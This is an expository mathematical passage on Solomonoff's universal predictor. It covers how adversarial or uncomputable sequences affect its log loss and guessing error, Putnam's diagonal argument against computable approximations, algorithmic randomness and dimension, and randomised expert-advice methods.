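Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, derives the inequality for mixtures in general and remarks that it takes some getting used to, because the first term, K(ν), does not depend on the source. Only the second term depends on how well ν describes the source, and a longer description can reduce it. The best model may therefore change with n, as more data make a more detailed description worthwhile.

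M's forecasts still converge to the true probabilities for some uncomputable sources. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, considers a source outside the class with a model inside it whose relative entropy from the source never exceeds a constant c. The bound on M's total error still holds, with c added to the term for the model's complexity. For example, suppose the probability of a 1 at step t is either 1/2 + 1/(4t) or 1/2 − 1/(4t), and an incompressible sequence decides which. No program can calculate these probabilities. But the fair coin's relative entropy from the source is only about 0.3 bits over the whole infinite sequence, so M's forecasts converge to the source's with probability 1.

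If the relative entropy grows without limit but more slowly than n, M's average regret still goes to zero, but individual forecasts can keep failing, as they do at the attacker's turns.

### Stable frequencies with lasting damage

A source can do much more harm than the attacker even if its frequencies converge. Take a fixed sequence β that is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin. At step t, the source emits a 1 with probability 3/4 if the tth symbol of β is 1, and with probability 1/4 if it is 0. In the long run, half of these probabilities are 3/4 and half are 1/4, so the share of 1s converges to 1/2 with probability 1.

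Someone who knew β would lose 0.811 bits per symbol on average, which is the entropy of a coin with bias 1/4. M loses 1 bit per symbol. Each output symbol is the matching symbol of β, flipped independently with probability 1/4. With probability 1, the resulting sequence is itself Martin-Löf random for the fair coin. On such a sequence, M's total loss is never more than a fixed number of bits below that of a forecaster who always says 1/2. The gap between M's loss and that of the source's own probabilities therefore keeps growing by about 0.189 bits per symbol. After a million symbols it is about 189,000 bits, compared with at most 330 for the first attack.

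The general bound shows why a better model does not help. The fair coin has a short description, but its relative entropy from this source is 0.189n bits. A model that stores the first m symbols of β reduces the relative entropy by 0.189m bits, but this lengthens its description by about m bits because β is incompressible.

| Source | Share of 1s | M's excess loss over the source's own probabilities |
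|---|---|---|
| Doubling blocks | swings for ever | bounded |
| Runs that end when M is confident and the share has swung | swings for ever | at most of order log² n |
| Biases near 1/2, with deviations of 1/(4t) | converges to 1/2 | bounded |
| Biases of 1/4 and 3/4 set by a random sequence | converges to 1/2 | about 0.189n |

The first attacker would also do more harm if it didn't have to keep the share of 1s swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose it instead switches symbols whenever M's probability for a repeat exceeds 0.9. When the symbol repeats, M has given the repeat a probability of at most 0.9, so it loses at least 0.152 bits. When the symbol switches, M loses more than 3.3 bits. M therefore loses at least 0.152 bits on every symbol after the first. Switches must then be frequent, at least about one in every 46 symbols in the long run, because otherwise M would have lost less by following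 a model with a low rate of change. Keeping the share of 1s swinging rules out this strategy, because it forces switches to become ever rarer.

### Information that no predictor can recover

M's loss on the random biases comes from the difficulty of the class of sources, not from a defect in M. Ryabko measures this difficulty by the class's channel capacity, a concept from communication theory. Suppose someone draws a source from the class at random and shows an observer its first n symbols. The capacity is the most information, in bits, that these symbols can give about which source was drawn, over all ways of making the draw. Ryabko shows that some predictor has an average excess loss of at most the capacity divided by n, plus a term of order (log n)/n, on every source in the class. Conversely, for every predictor and every n, the class contains sources on which the average excess loss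 exceeds or comes arbitrarily close to the capacity divided by n.

For the class that allows any sequence of biases of 1/4 and 3/4, the capacity is 0.189 bits per symbol, the same as for a channel that flips a quarter of its symbols. No predictor, computable or not, can do better than this on the whole class.

The first attack belongs to a much smaller class. For sources that each emit one fixed sequence, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different beginnings of length n. Fewer than 2^400 strings of a million symbols have at most 20 turns, so the capacity is below 400 bits in total. Even if the attacker chooses among these strings with perfect knowledge of M, the choice adds almost no new information per symbol. The harm comes from incompressible information that keeps arriving at a steady rate, whether or not it changes the frequencies.

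Sources that change at a steady rate lie between these cases. Ryabko considers coins whose bias changes at arbitrary times, with the changes making up at most a fraction α of the steps. A predictor loses up to α(1 − ½ log α) bits per symbol relearning the bias after each change. If α is 1 per cent, this is 0.043 bits, and locating the changes can add up to another 0.081. Both losses vanish as changes become rarer. But Ryabko notes that if the source may switch to rules with longer and longer memory, the sequence can become completely unpredictable even though α stays small, because each change can bring in a lot of new information.

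### Which classes of sources can a predictor handle?

In a 2009 paper, Ryabko studied which classes of sources have a predictor whose expected excess loss per symbol goes to zero on every source in the class. The class can be any set of measures, including ones that are not computable or stationary. If such a predictor exists, then a mixture of countably many members of the class also works. Ryabko later showed that for any class and any predictor, there is a mixture over the class whose expected loss after n symbols, on every member, exceeds the predictor's by at most 8 log n bits plus a smaller term of order log log n. For a million symbols, the main term is about 160 bits. The bound also holds for classes like the random biases, where even the best predictor's loss per symbol stays positive.

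These theorems support Solomonoff's use of a mixture. They do not show that M's own class is large enough, and for the source with random biases it is not. But M also works for many sources that no program can compute, including most stationary sources. Boris Ryabko showed in 1988 that a mixture of finite-memory models, in which the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols, predicts every stationary source on average. Models with large k and rational probabilities come arbitrarily close to any stationary source, measured by loss per symbol. M contains a computable mixture of these models, so M's average regret goes to zero on every stationary source, ergodic or not.

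The result holds only for averages over time. The same 1988 work shows that no predictor can make its error go to zero at every step for all stationary sources. There is also no single rate at which the average must fall.

Nobody expects a text or a stock market to be exactly stationary, but people hope that some stationary model will predict it well enough. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary predictor exists …*, ask whether one predictor can work for every source that has such a model. They prove that none can, and their proof shows that requiring such a model to exist rules out far fewer sources than it seems to.

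For any infinite sequence, the proof builds a stationary ergodic source that predicts it. The source uses a counter with states 1, 2, 3 and so on. From state j, the counter moves to j + 1 with probability j²/(j + 1)², and otherwise returns to 1. In state j, the source emits the jth symbol of the chosen sequence. The counter returns often enough to have a stationary distribution, in which it is in state 1 about 61 per cent of the time. If it starts there, it runs through the first n states without returning with probability 1/n². The source therefore gives the first n symbols of the sequence a probability of at least 0.61/n², and its total loss on them is at most 2 log n + 0.7 bits. For a million symbols, this is about 41 bits.

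The chosen sequence can be the adversary's, whose frequencies never converge. The model's frequencies converge on almost every run it produces, but its predictions on this exceptional run are still excellent. Every sequence has such a model, so a predictor that handled all of these sources would have to handle every possible sequence. That is impossible, because for any predictor, an adversary can construct a sequence that makes every guess wrong.

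The trick requires a counter with infinitely many states, so that the model can contain the whole sequence. But Ryabko and Ryabko point out that if the models have only finitely many hidden states, one predictor handles every source that at least one of the models handles. M is such a predictor. A model with finitely many states has a finite table of probabilities, and replacing them with close enough fractions gives a computable model with a finite description and an arbitrarily small increase in loss per symbol. An infinite table that encodes an incompressible sequence can't be replaced by a computable one in this way.

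### Regret when every model is wrong

So far, predictors have mostly been compared with the source's own probabilities. If the source lies outside the class, a predictor can instead be compared with the best model in the class. Vituri and Feder (2026) do this in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, using a class of models and a larger set of sources that may generate the data. For each source, they define the predictor's expected regret as its relative entropy minus the best model's. They then look for the smallest expected regret that a predictor can guarantee across all sources in the set.

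For sequential prediction, the answer is a capacity minus a penalty. As before, someone draws the source at random, and the first term is the information the data give about the draw. The penalty is the average relative entropy between the source and the nearest model in the class. The worst case is the way of drawing the source that maximizes the difference. A source far from every model can be hard to identify, but even the best model predicts it badly, and the penalty accounts for that.

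When each outcome comes independently from the same distribution, the worst draws concentrate, under mild conditions, on sources in or near the model class. The regret is then close to what it would be if one of the models were true. Vituri and Feder conclude that the difficulty depends mainly on the size of the model class rather than the size of the set of sources. They also describe an exception where the models have one adjustable parameter but sources just outside the class have infinitely many. In that case, the regret for the model class alone grows like log n, while the upper bound, which includes nearby sources, grows like log² n.

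The independence assumption excludes all the changing sources above. M's regret bound against each computable model holds on every sequence, so it does not require independence. Even on the source with random biases, M's total loss never exceeds that of a forecaster who always predicts 1/2 by more than the few bits needed to describe a fair coin.

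## Can an adversary who knows its forecasts make it wrong every time?

An adversary who can look up M's probabilities can make every guess M makes wrong. At each step the adversary emits the symbol that is less likely under M, or, in a tie, the one that isn't M's guess. M's two probabilities sum to at most 1, so the emitted symbol always had probability 1/2 or less.

The attacker who kept the share of 1s swinging between 1/3 and 2/3 could manage only about 20 turns in a million symbols. An adversary who gives up the swings can choose every symbol to go against the forecast. Hilary Putnam used a similar construction against computable predictors, and it has since appeared under several names. In the mailing list thread *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, Ebtekar (2022) asked how well Solomonoff's method performs on arbitrary sequences. David Dowe replied that versions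 of the construction, which he calls the elusive model paradox, go back to Michael Scriven in 1965, to David Lewis and Jane Richardson in 1966, and to Solomonoff himself.

### What the attack costs

M's probability for a string is at most the product of its forecasts for the successive symbols. Each forecast is at most 1/2, so M gives the first n symbols a probability of at most 2^(−n). Dominance over the fair coin keeps that probability from falling much lower. If the fair coin has a weight of 2^(−10) in M, then

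2^(−n−10) ≤ M(first n symbols) ≤ 2^(−n).

M's total loss is therefore between n and n + 10 bits. It loses at least 1 bit on every symbol, but the excess over 1 bit per symbol totals at most 10 bits over the whole infinite sequence. Ebtekar reaches the same conclusion from a program that stores the string and prints it. This program is only a constant number of bits longer than the string, so the probability M assigns to the string cannot be far below 2^(−n).

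The limit on the excess forces M's forecasts towards 1/2. If M gives the emitted symbol a probability of 1/2 − d, its loss is 1 − log(1 − 2d) bits, which is at least 1 + 2.885d. The shortfalls d therefore sum to at most 10/2.885, or about 3.5. A forecast of 0.4 or less adds at least 0.322 bits to the excess, so it can occur at most 31 times. A forecast of 0.49 or less can occur at most 343 times. M's guess is still wrong at all the remaining steps, but there M gives the two symbols almost equal probabilities. Dowe points out in the same discussion that when an adversary always picks the unexpected symbol, the two probabilities might be as close as 0.499999 and 0.500001.

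Normalising M changes none of these figures. It never lowers the probability of a string, so the lower limit still holds. The adversary still picks a symbol with probability at most 1/2.

The sequence α, on which M's forecasts never settle, comes from a similar rule based on M's probability for the whole string. If M has lost extra bits, the rule can select a symbol to which M gives more than 1/2, so M's gains and losses can cancel forever. Hutter and Muchnik mention in a footnote that one could compare each forecast with 1/2 instead. M then never gains on any symbol, so nothing cancels its losses and its forecasts have to converge. This argument covers only the version of M that the adversary uses. Another universal mixture stays within a fixed number of bits of M, but its forecasts may fall on either side of 1/2, and the argument doesn't show that they converge.

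### The adversary produces coin tosses

By Levin's criterion, a sequence is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin if M's value on its first n bits never exceeds a constant multiple of 2^(−n). On the adversary's sequence, this value never exceeds 2^(−n) itself, so the sequence is random and its share of 1s converges to 1/2.

In *Predictability and Randomness*, Schubert (1977) states the same criterion for every lower semicomputable predictor: none beats the true measure by more than a fixed number of bits. So on the adversary's sequence, always forecasting 1/2 is within a constant of the best any such predictor can do.

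Against a weaker predictor such as Laplace's rule, the same strategy gives a very different result. It produces 010101…, because the rule gives a higher probability to whichever symbol has appeared more often and the adversary then emits the other. Laplace's rule is wrong every time, even though a simple program predicts the sequence perfectly. M contains that program and every other computable predictor, so the adversary has to avoid every pattern that any of them could use to predict the sequence, which makes the result indistinguishable from noise.

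As with the earlier attacker's sequence, M's losses add up without limit, so no program can generate this one.

The convergence of the frequencies also follows from a direct calculation, which shows how fast they must converge. Let f be the share of 1s among the first n symbols, and let H(f) = −f log f − (1 − f) log(1 − f), the entropy of a coin with bias f. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator loses at most n·H(f) + ½ log n + 1 bits on those symbols. Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe the estimator, so that M loses at most 20 bits more. Since M loses at least n bits on the adversary's sequence,

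n · (1 − H(f)) ≤ ½ log n + 21.

H(f) equals 1 only when f is 1/2, so the share of 1s has to stay close to 1/2.

| Symbols | Lowest possible share of 1s | Highest possible share of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.405 | 0.595 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4967 | 0.5033 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.49988 | 0.50012 |

These limits hold with certainty for this one sequence, whereas the usual law of large numbers holds with probability 1. An adversary who wants M to be wrong every time cannot choose the frequencies.

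### Diverging frequencies force some right guesses

By the same calculation, if a source's frequencies never converge, M's total loss is infinitely often lower than that of a forecaster who always says 1/2. The source's share of 1s has different upper and lower limits, and at least one of them is not 1/2, so the share is at least some fixed distance from 1/2 infinitely often. Whenever the share after n symbols is f, M's total loss is at most n·H(f) + ½ log n + 21 bits. This is lower than the other forecaster's loss by about 1 − H(f) bits per symbol, or 0.082 bits per symbol at a share of 1/3.

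M loses at least 1 bit on every wrong guess, so the number of wrong guesses cannot exceed its total loss in bits. M has therefore made at least as many right guesses as it has saved bits. The table assumes the same 20-bit description of the estimator.

| Share of 1s after a million symbols | Saving per symbol, before the fixed costs | Right guesses M must have made |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.00029 bits | at least 257 |
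| 0.45 | 0.0072 bits | at least 7,190 |
| 0.40 | 0.029 bits | at least 29,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.082 bits | at least 81,600 |
| 1/4 | 0.189 bits | at least 188,600 |

Near 1/2 the saving shrinks with the square of the distance, so the adversary can produce small swings while letting M be right only rarely. Suppose the adversary forces every fiftieth symbol to follow the doubling blocks and chooses the other 49 to make M wrong. M is then wrong at least 98 per cent of the time. Among those 49 in every 50 symbols, the share of 1s converges to 1/2, because otherwise M would do better by following a program that knows the forced symbols and estimates the frequency of the rest. The share of 1s among the forced symbols swings between 1/3 and 2/3, so the overall share swings between about 0.497 and 0.503 forever. If the adversary forces only one symbol in a thousand, M is wrong at least 99.9 per cent of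 the time and the swings are smaller. So although the frequencies must converge if M is always wrong, they can diverge if it is almost always wrong.

### Dimension measures the most M can save

A sequence is either random or not, but a theory of dimension distinguishes degrees among those that are not. In *The Dimensions of Individual Strings and Sequences*, Lutz defines the dimension of a sequence through betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each symbol, bets all of it, split between 0 and 1. In a fair game, the stake on the symbol that occurs doubles and the gambler loses the rest. A gambler who splits the money in proportion to M's probabilities has about 2^n · M(x) after a string x of length n. On the adversary's sequence, this amount stays between 1/1,024 and 1.

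Lutz then makes the game unfavourable. The winning stake grows by a factor of only 2^s, where s is less than 1. *Point-to-set Principle and Constructive Dimension Faithfulness*, a 2024 paper that uses the same definition, writes the rule as

2^s · d(w) = d(w0) + d(w1),

where d(w) is the gambler's money after the string w. The smaller s is, the better the gambler has to predict. The dimension of a sequence is the threshold value of s above which some lower semicomputable betting strategy can still make unlimited money on it. A computable sequence has dimension 0, because a gambler who knows it can win at any s above zero. A Martin-Löf random sequence has dimension 1.

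Dimension also measures compressibility. Elvira Mayordomo proved that it equals the lower limit of K(first n symbols)/n. Lutz also relates it to Ludwig Staiger's result on how fast an optimal gambler's money grows. Staiger's result means that the upper limit of M's average saving per symbol is exactly 1 minus the dimension. For a sequence of dimension 0.9, M's average saving therefore comes close to a tenth of a bit per symbol infinitely often, however the sequence arises.

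Lutz proves that a sequence whose share of 1s converges to β has dimension at most H(β). The dimension can be much lower, since 010101… has a share of 1/2 and dimension 0. *Dimension and Relative Frequencies*, by Gu and Lutz, extends the theory to frequencies that do not converge. It considers sets of sequences defined only by the long-run behavior of their frequencies. Each sequence in such a set has a lower limit of H(f) as the frequency f varies along the sequence, and the dimension of the set is the least upper bound of these limits.

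For the set of all sequences whose share of 1s has a lower limit of 1/3 and an upper limit of 2/3, the dimension is H(1/3), or 0.918. An adversary who produces these swings must let M save at least 0.082 bits per symbol infinitely often, but need not let it save appreciably more. If the limits are 0.49 and 0.51, the dimension is 0.9997. Gu and Lutz also calculate the strong dimension, which uses an upper limit where the dimension uses a lower one. For swings between 1/3 and 2/3, it is 1. Between the extremes, M's average saving can fall back almost to zero if the share of 1s stays near 1/2 for long enough.

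A sequence can have dimension 1 without being random. One of Lutz's examples is a coin whose probability of a 1 at step t is 1/2 + 1/√(t + 4), counting from t = 0. The bias approaches 1/2, but so slowly that the squared deviations have an infinite sum. Every sequence that is random for this source has dimension 1, but none is random for the fair coin. The expected saving grows without limit, but only about as fast as 2 log n. Even someone who knew the biases would save only about 37 bits in a million symbols.

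### Which regularities survive a small departure from randomness?

An adversary might let M save a few bits to try to upset the frequencies. V'yugin's *Instability of Probability Laws with Respect to Small Violations of Algorithmic Randomness* (2011) studies whether laws of probability still hold when such savings are allowed. For the fair coin, a sequence is Martin-Löf random when the shortest program whose output begins with its first n symbols is never more than a constant number of bits shorter than n. V'yugin relaxes this condition by replacing the constant with a slowly growing amount σ(n). A law is stable if, for some computable σ that grows without limit, it still holds for every sequence that meets the relaxed condition.

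Claus-Peter Schnorr and Vladimir Vovk showed that the law of large numbers for coin tosses holds for any computable σ that grows more slowly than n, so the share of 1s still converges to 1/2. This is because, by the entropy calculation, a program could save bits in proportion to n if the share kept returning to a fixed distance from 1/2. For example, if M saves 1,000 bits in the first million symbols, the share of 1s still has to lie between 0.481 and 0.519.

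More delicate laws require σ to grow more slowly. One is the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes the largest fluctuations of a fair coin. The number of 1s in n flips keeps returning to distances of about √(½ n ln ln n) from n/2, but exceeds that distance by any fixed percentage only finitely often. This law holds only if σ grows more slowly than log log n, which is about 4.3 for a million symbols. V'yugin (2014), in *On Stability Property of Probability Laws with Respect to Small Violations of Algorithmic Randomness*, reports the same limit for the law for the longest run of heads.

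Averages in general ergodic systems can behave very differently. A process starts at an infinite sequence ω, and at each step a fixed transformation T, which preserves the fair-coin measure, moves it to a new point. The average is the fraction of steps at which the current point lies in some chosen set. If ω is Martin-Löf random, Birkhoff's theorem applies and the average converges.

V'yugin proves that however slowly a computable σ grows, there is a computable ergodic transformation and a starting point ω within σ of full randomness for which the average never converges. In the construction, the average falls below a small number 2r infinitely often and rises to at least 1/16 infinitely often. The share of 1s in ω itself still converges to 1/2, so this does not contradict the law of large numbers. The divergent average describes visits along the trajectory that starts at ω.

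Most trajectories seldom visit the chosen set, but stage s of the construction reserves a region of probability roughly 2^(−s) where trajectories behave like coin tosses for a long time. A starting point placed in that region loses about s bits of randomness. Since V'yugin knows σ in advance, he can make the stages so long that σ has already grown by more than s when those bits are needed.

The 2011 paper also describes a single non-ergodic transformation for which every σ fails, and leaves open whether such an ergodic transformation exists. The 2014 paper shows that for each ergodic transformation and computable bounded measurement, some σ is safe. Which σ is safe depends on the system, so no single σ can be chosen in advance for all of them.

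In the 2011 paper, V'yugin constructs a computable, stationary and ergodic source with very low entropy, and a sequence that is almost random for it. On this sequence, the compressed length per symbol swings forever between a value near zero and at least 1/4, whereas on a fully random sequence it would converge to the entropy. M's average loss swings in the same way. By dominance, M still predicts about as well as the source's own probabilities, whose average loss also fails to converge.

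### Wrong guesses matter more under some scoring rules

The adversary does little harm to M's total log loss, which never exceeds that of a fair coin by more than 10 bits. But if we count only wrong guesses, M does very badly on the same sequence. After a million symbols it has made a million mistakes, while always guessing whichever symbol turned out to be more common would have led to at most 500,000.

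Tor Lattimore, replying to Ebtekar, argues that for any deterministic guesser, some sequence makes it wrong at all T steps. One of the two constant guessers is wrong at most T/2 times on that sequence, so the regret is at least T/2. The same bound holds for any refinement of M whose guesses are a fixed function of the past.

M does even worse against the adversary than Lattimore's argument requires. The adversary's sequence is random for the fair coin, and so is the record of which symbols any given computable rule guesses correctly. Every computable rule therefore gets half of the adversary's symbols right in the long run, while M gets none right.

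The difference comes from how each scoring rule treats forecasts near 1/2. Forecasts of 0.501 and 0.999 lead to the same guess, so they incur the same penalty if the other symbol occurs. Under log loss, the penalty is just over 1 bit for the first and almost 10 bits for the second. The adversary exploits the sudden change of guess at 1/2, where an arbitrarily small difference in probability determines whether the guess is right.

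A smoother scoring rule greatly reduces M's regret on this sequence. Suppose a predictor's loss at each step is 1 minus the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. M's loss is then 1/2 plus the shortfall d at each step, for a total of at most 500,003.5 after a million symbols. The share of 1s must lie between 0.4967 and 0.5033, so the better constant guesser has a total loss of at least 496,700. M's regret is therefore at most about 3,300, compared with at least 500,000 when only its guesses are scored.

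Marcus Hutter explains in the discussion that a Bayesian mixture such as M works on any sequence under log loss, but that other scoring rules need a different way of combining predictors. If the penalty is linear and the predictor may choose any value between 0 and 1, a suitable method does not need to randomise, but a predictor that has to choose 0 or 1 must. For some smooth and convex penalties, regret can be as low as order log T. Lattimore adds that this generally requires the penalty, or the set of available choices, to be curved.

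### Guessing at random

Even an adversary who knows a method completely cannot know the result of a future random draw. The simplest way to use this is to draw each guess from M's own probabilities, which gets about half of the guesses right against the adversary above. But this does badly on an ordinary biased coin. If a coin lands 1 with probability 1/3, a guesser who says 1 a third of the time is wrong with probability 4/9, while one who always says 0 is wrong only a third of the time. The regret is about 111,000 in a million tosses.

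Prediction with expert advice is the study of how to combine many predictors, called experts, without assuming anything about the source. The obvious strategy is to copy whichever expert has made the fewest mistakes so far. This fails if two experts take turns being right, because the expert in the lead can be wrong every time. With infinitely many experts, there may also be no leader to copy. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) analyses a method based on this strategy that handles both cases.

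Hutter and Poland repair both faults. Each expert has a complexity k, which is its description length in bits multiplied by 0.693, and complex experts start with a handicap. The method also draws a random number q for each expert from an exponential distribution with mean 1. At step t it copies the expert with the lowest value of

past mistakes + √t · (k − q).

When several experts have similar records, the random numbers largely determine which one the predictor copies, and the adversary cannot predict the choice. When one expert is ahead by much more than √t, the random numbers rarely change the choice. On any sequence of T symbols, the predictor's expected number of mistakes is at most (k + 2)√T more than the number made by an expert with complexity k.

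For an expert with a 10-bit description, k is 6.9, and the bound is about 8,900 extra mistakes in a million guesses. That is less than 1 per cent of the guesses, whereas a deterministic guesser's extra mistakes can reach 50 per cent. In 100 million guesses the bound rises to about 89,000, or less than 0.1 per cent. The average regret therefore goes to zero, whether or not the frequencies converge.

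The bound grows in proportion to k, so it is weaker for complicated experts. Hutter and Poland improve it for these experts by running the method separately on each level of complexity, then running it again to choose among the levels. The regret bound then grows roughly as 2√(2Tk). Over a million guesses, their detailed bound for an expert with a 100-bit description falls from about 71,000 extra mistakes to about 35,000. For a 10-bit expert, the extra layer raises the bound from 8,900 to about 14,600.

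If the forecaster draws its random numbers only once, at the start, an adversary who watches its guesses could eventually work out the numbers and exploit them. Hutter and Poland show that drawing new numbers at every step preserves the bound, even against an adversary who knows the method and sees all past guesses.

Their theory allows any countable collection of experts, and they mention the class of all computable predictors as the largest that computation permits. No program can run the method on that whole class, because no program can list all and only the predictors that always give an answer. Ebtekar suggests including every program and assigning the maximum penalty whenever one fails to answer, but the resulting method, like M, is an ideal that can't be computed.

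No guesser can guarantee a regret much below order √T. On fair coin tosses, every method makes T/2 mistakes on average, however it uses randomness. The better of the two constant guessers, chosen with hindsight, makes about √(T/(2π)) fewer on average, because the tosses rarely split evenly. For a million tosses, the difference is about 399. So for any method, some sequence produces a regret at least that large.

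## Can computable approximations be fooled where the ideal predictor is not?

An adversary that defeats M has to use M's forecasts, which no program can calculate, so no program can generate the adversary's sequence. Any predictor used in practice must be computable, so an adversary can run its program too. The sequence that defeats this predictor is then computable, and M can learn to predict it.

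### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought that a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern and be computable itself. Sterkenburg gives a short modern proof that no predictor can do both. The proof uses a source that runs the predictor and always emits a symbol to which the predictor gave probability at most 1/2. If the predictor is computable, the sequence is too, yet the predictor's forecasts never converge to its symbols.

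A program that calculates a forecast to finite precision may be unable to tell whether the forecast is exactly 1/2. But it can calculate the forecast to within 0.01 and emit the symbol that looks less likely. The predictor's exact probability for that symbol is at most 0.51, so the predictor loses at least 0.97 bits on every symbol.

M learns the same sequence with little loss, because a program that generates it needs only the predictor's program and a short routine that picks the symbol the predictor rates less likely. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe and the routine takes 50, M loses at most 1,050 bits and makes at most 1,050 wrong guesses on the whole infinite sequence. The predictor loses at least 970,000 bits in the first million symbols.

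The sequence on which a predictor fails can be very simple. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) breaks ties in Putnam's construction by emitting a 0, so a predictor that always forecasts 1/2 fails on a sequence of all 0s. A predictor is easy to repair for one such sequence, because an equal mixture of it and a predictor that assigns the sequence probability 1 loses at most 1 bit in total on that sequence. But the mixture is also computable, so Putnam's construction produces a new sequence on which it fails.

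Solomonoff accepted this consequence, writing that any computable method will make "catastrophically poor" predictions for a wide range of regularities (quoted in Brand and Dowe, 2016, *The IMP game*). Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find a similar conflict for probabilities assigned to sentences of arithmetic.

### A computable source whose frequencies never converge

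The attack that switches symbols once M assigns a high probability to a repeat also works on a computable predictor. As before, each run ends once the predicted probability of a repeat exceeds 0.9 and the share of 1s has risen above 2/3 or fallen below 1/3. A program can check these conditions, with a small margin for rounding, so this time the sequence is computable. Its frequencies never converge, and the predictor's log loss is more than 3.3 bits at every switch.

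This requires assuming that if one symbol keeps repeating, the predictor's probability for another repeat eventually exceeds 0.9. Otherwise a run might never end. The frequencies would then converge, but the predictor would still fail, because it would keep losing more than a tenth of a bit on every repeat.

Suppose the predictor gives probability 1 − 1/t to a repeat at position t. The attack produces ten 1s, then twenty-one 0s, and after that each run slightly more than doubles the length of the sequence. The table is based on an assumed total of 150 bits to describe the predictor and the attack.

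| Symbols | Turns so far | Predictor's total loss | Upper limit on M's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 49 bits | 150 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 205 bits | 150 bits |
| 1,000,000,000 | 26 | 460 bits | 150 bits |

The predictor gives every turn a probability below 0.1 forever, but M can do so at most 45 times. The difference grows slowly because large swings in the share of 1s need ever longer runs, whatever the predictor. Putnam's adversary does not need these swings, and it makes the same predictor lose far more. It alternates 0s and 1s almost from the start, and the predictor loses about 18.5 million bits in a million symbols.

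### More computing moves the problem but does not remove it

The usual way to approximate M is to limit the length and running time of the programs in the mixture. Larger limits admit more sources, so one might raise them as the sequence grows. But if a program sets the limits, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program sets them, Sterkenburg points out that it is hard to maintain that the ideal is within practical reach.

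M's forecasts are also harder to approximate than M itself. A program can list rising underestimates that converge to M(x), but a forecast is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and as the estimates of both numbers rise, their ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg shows that no program can list rising underestimates that converge to the forecasts. If one could, an adversary could emit 1s until the underestimate of the probability of another 1 exceeded 1/2, emit a single 0, and repeat. Every run of 1s would end, because M would learn to predict 1 if the 1s continued forever. The result would be a computable sequence on which M gives infinitely many symbols a probability below 1/2, which is impossible because M's total loss on it is finite. Sterkenburg's earlier paper, *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), concludes that Solomonoff's and Levin's attempt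 to avoid Putnam's argument ultimately fails too.

To defeat a computable predictor, the adversary's program has to calculate the predictor's forecast at every step. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can calculate within n² steps. The sequence that defeats it cannot be one of these, so the source must use more computing time than that. A predictor with enough computing time is therefore safe from any source that uses much less, even though some computable source always defeats it.

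### Neth's dilemma

Two well-known objections to Solomonoff induction are that it is uncomputable and that its weights are arbitrary. The weights depend on description lengths, which vary with the choice of universal machine, in effect a programming language. In some languages, ten 0s followed by endless 1s has a shorter description than endless 0s. Neth argues that the standard replies to these objections conflict.

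Defenders of M answer the objection that it is arbitrary by pointing out that its different versions converge. Each version dominates every other, so after normalisation, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that, with probability 1, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event goes to zero. They answer the objection that M is uncomputable by saying that people can use computable approximations. But two computable approximations need not converge, because each gives probability zero to the sequence that defeats it, and the other may give that sequence a positive probability.

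Suppose one predictor always forecasts 1/2, while another starts by giving probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to an endless run of 0s. If only 0s appear, the second predictor's probability for another 0 passes 0.999 after nine symbols, while the first stays at 1/2. Neth cites a general theorem by Nielsen and Stewart. If one predictor gives positive probability to an event that the other gives probability zero, it also gives positive probability to their disagreement becoming maximal, meaning that the gap between their probabilities for some future event approaches 1.

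One reply is to admit only approximations that give probability zero to the same events, but then a computable sequence that defeats one of them has probability zero under all of them. Neth objects that this assumes more than that the world is computable, and Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid such extra assumptions. Another reply is that the ideal prior represents one's real beliefs and the approximations are only tools for calculating them, but Neth doubts that a physical reasoner can hold an uncomputable prior. People who regard a prior as a statement of personal assumptions can accept the dilemma, since they never expected all priors to agree.

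The convergence reply also has a more limited form: if two approximations both give positive weight to the true source, they converge to its probabilities and therefore to each other. They can disagree forever only about sources that at least one of them leaves out. This preserves agreement on a large class of sources, but the choice of computing limits then becomes an assumption about the world.

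### When earlier guesses distort later ones

Limits on computing can also cause errors on a source that was not designed around the predictor's forecasts. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) considers how to assign probabilities to the outputs of long computations before they finish. One approach, inspired by Solomonoff induction, samples probabilistic programs with limited running time, making shorter programs more likely and favouring those whose outputs match the answers already known. Garrabrant presents this approach as a failed attempt that is worth describing because the failure is surprising.

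The sequence E that defeats the computable approximation is built from a function f. Each value f(n) is 0 or 1 and takes 2^n steps to compute, and no faster program can predict it better than by giving 1 a probability of 1/3. At even positions, E copies f. At each odd position 2k + 1, E is 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10^k) is 1, and 0 otherwise. A program has n² steps to forecast position n of E.

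For k = 3, this links positions 7 and 1,000. At position 7, a program has 49 steps, but f(7) takes 128 and f(1,000) takes vastly more. Both therefore look like tosses of a coin with bias 1/3, so the chance that exactly one of them is 1 is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. At position 1,000, a program has a million steps, enough to calculate f(7) but not f(1,000), so the correct probability of a 1 there is still 1/3. Knowing E(7) would reveal whether f(1,000) is 1, but E(7) itself depends on f(1,000), so it is not yet known.

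Each program has nevertheless made its own guess at E(7), and this guess distorts the result. If f(7) is 0, positions 7 and 1,000 hold the same symbol, so a program that copies its guess from position 7 is right at both positions or wrong at both, while a program that guesses afresh, choosing 1 with probability 1/3, can be right at position 7 and wrong at position 1,000. Compared with guessing afresh, copying makes two right guesses 3 times as likely if the shared symbol is 1 and 1.5 times as likely if it is 0. If f(7) is 1, reversing the earlier guess has the same advantage.

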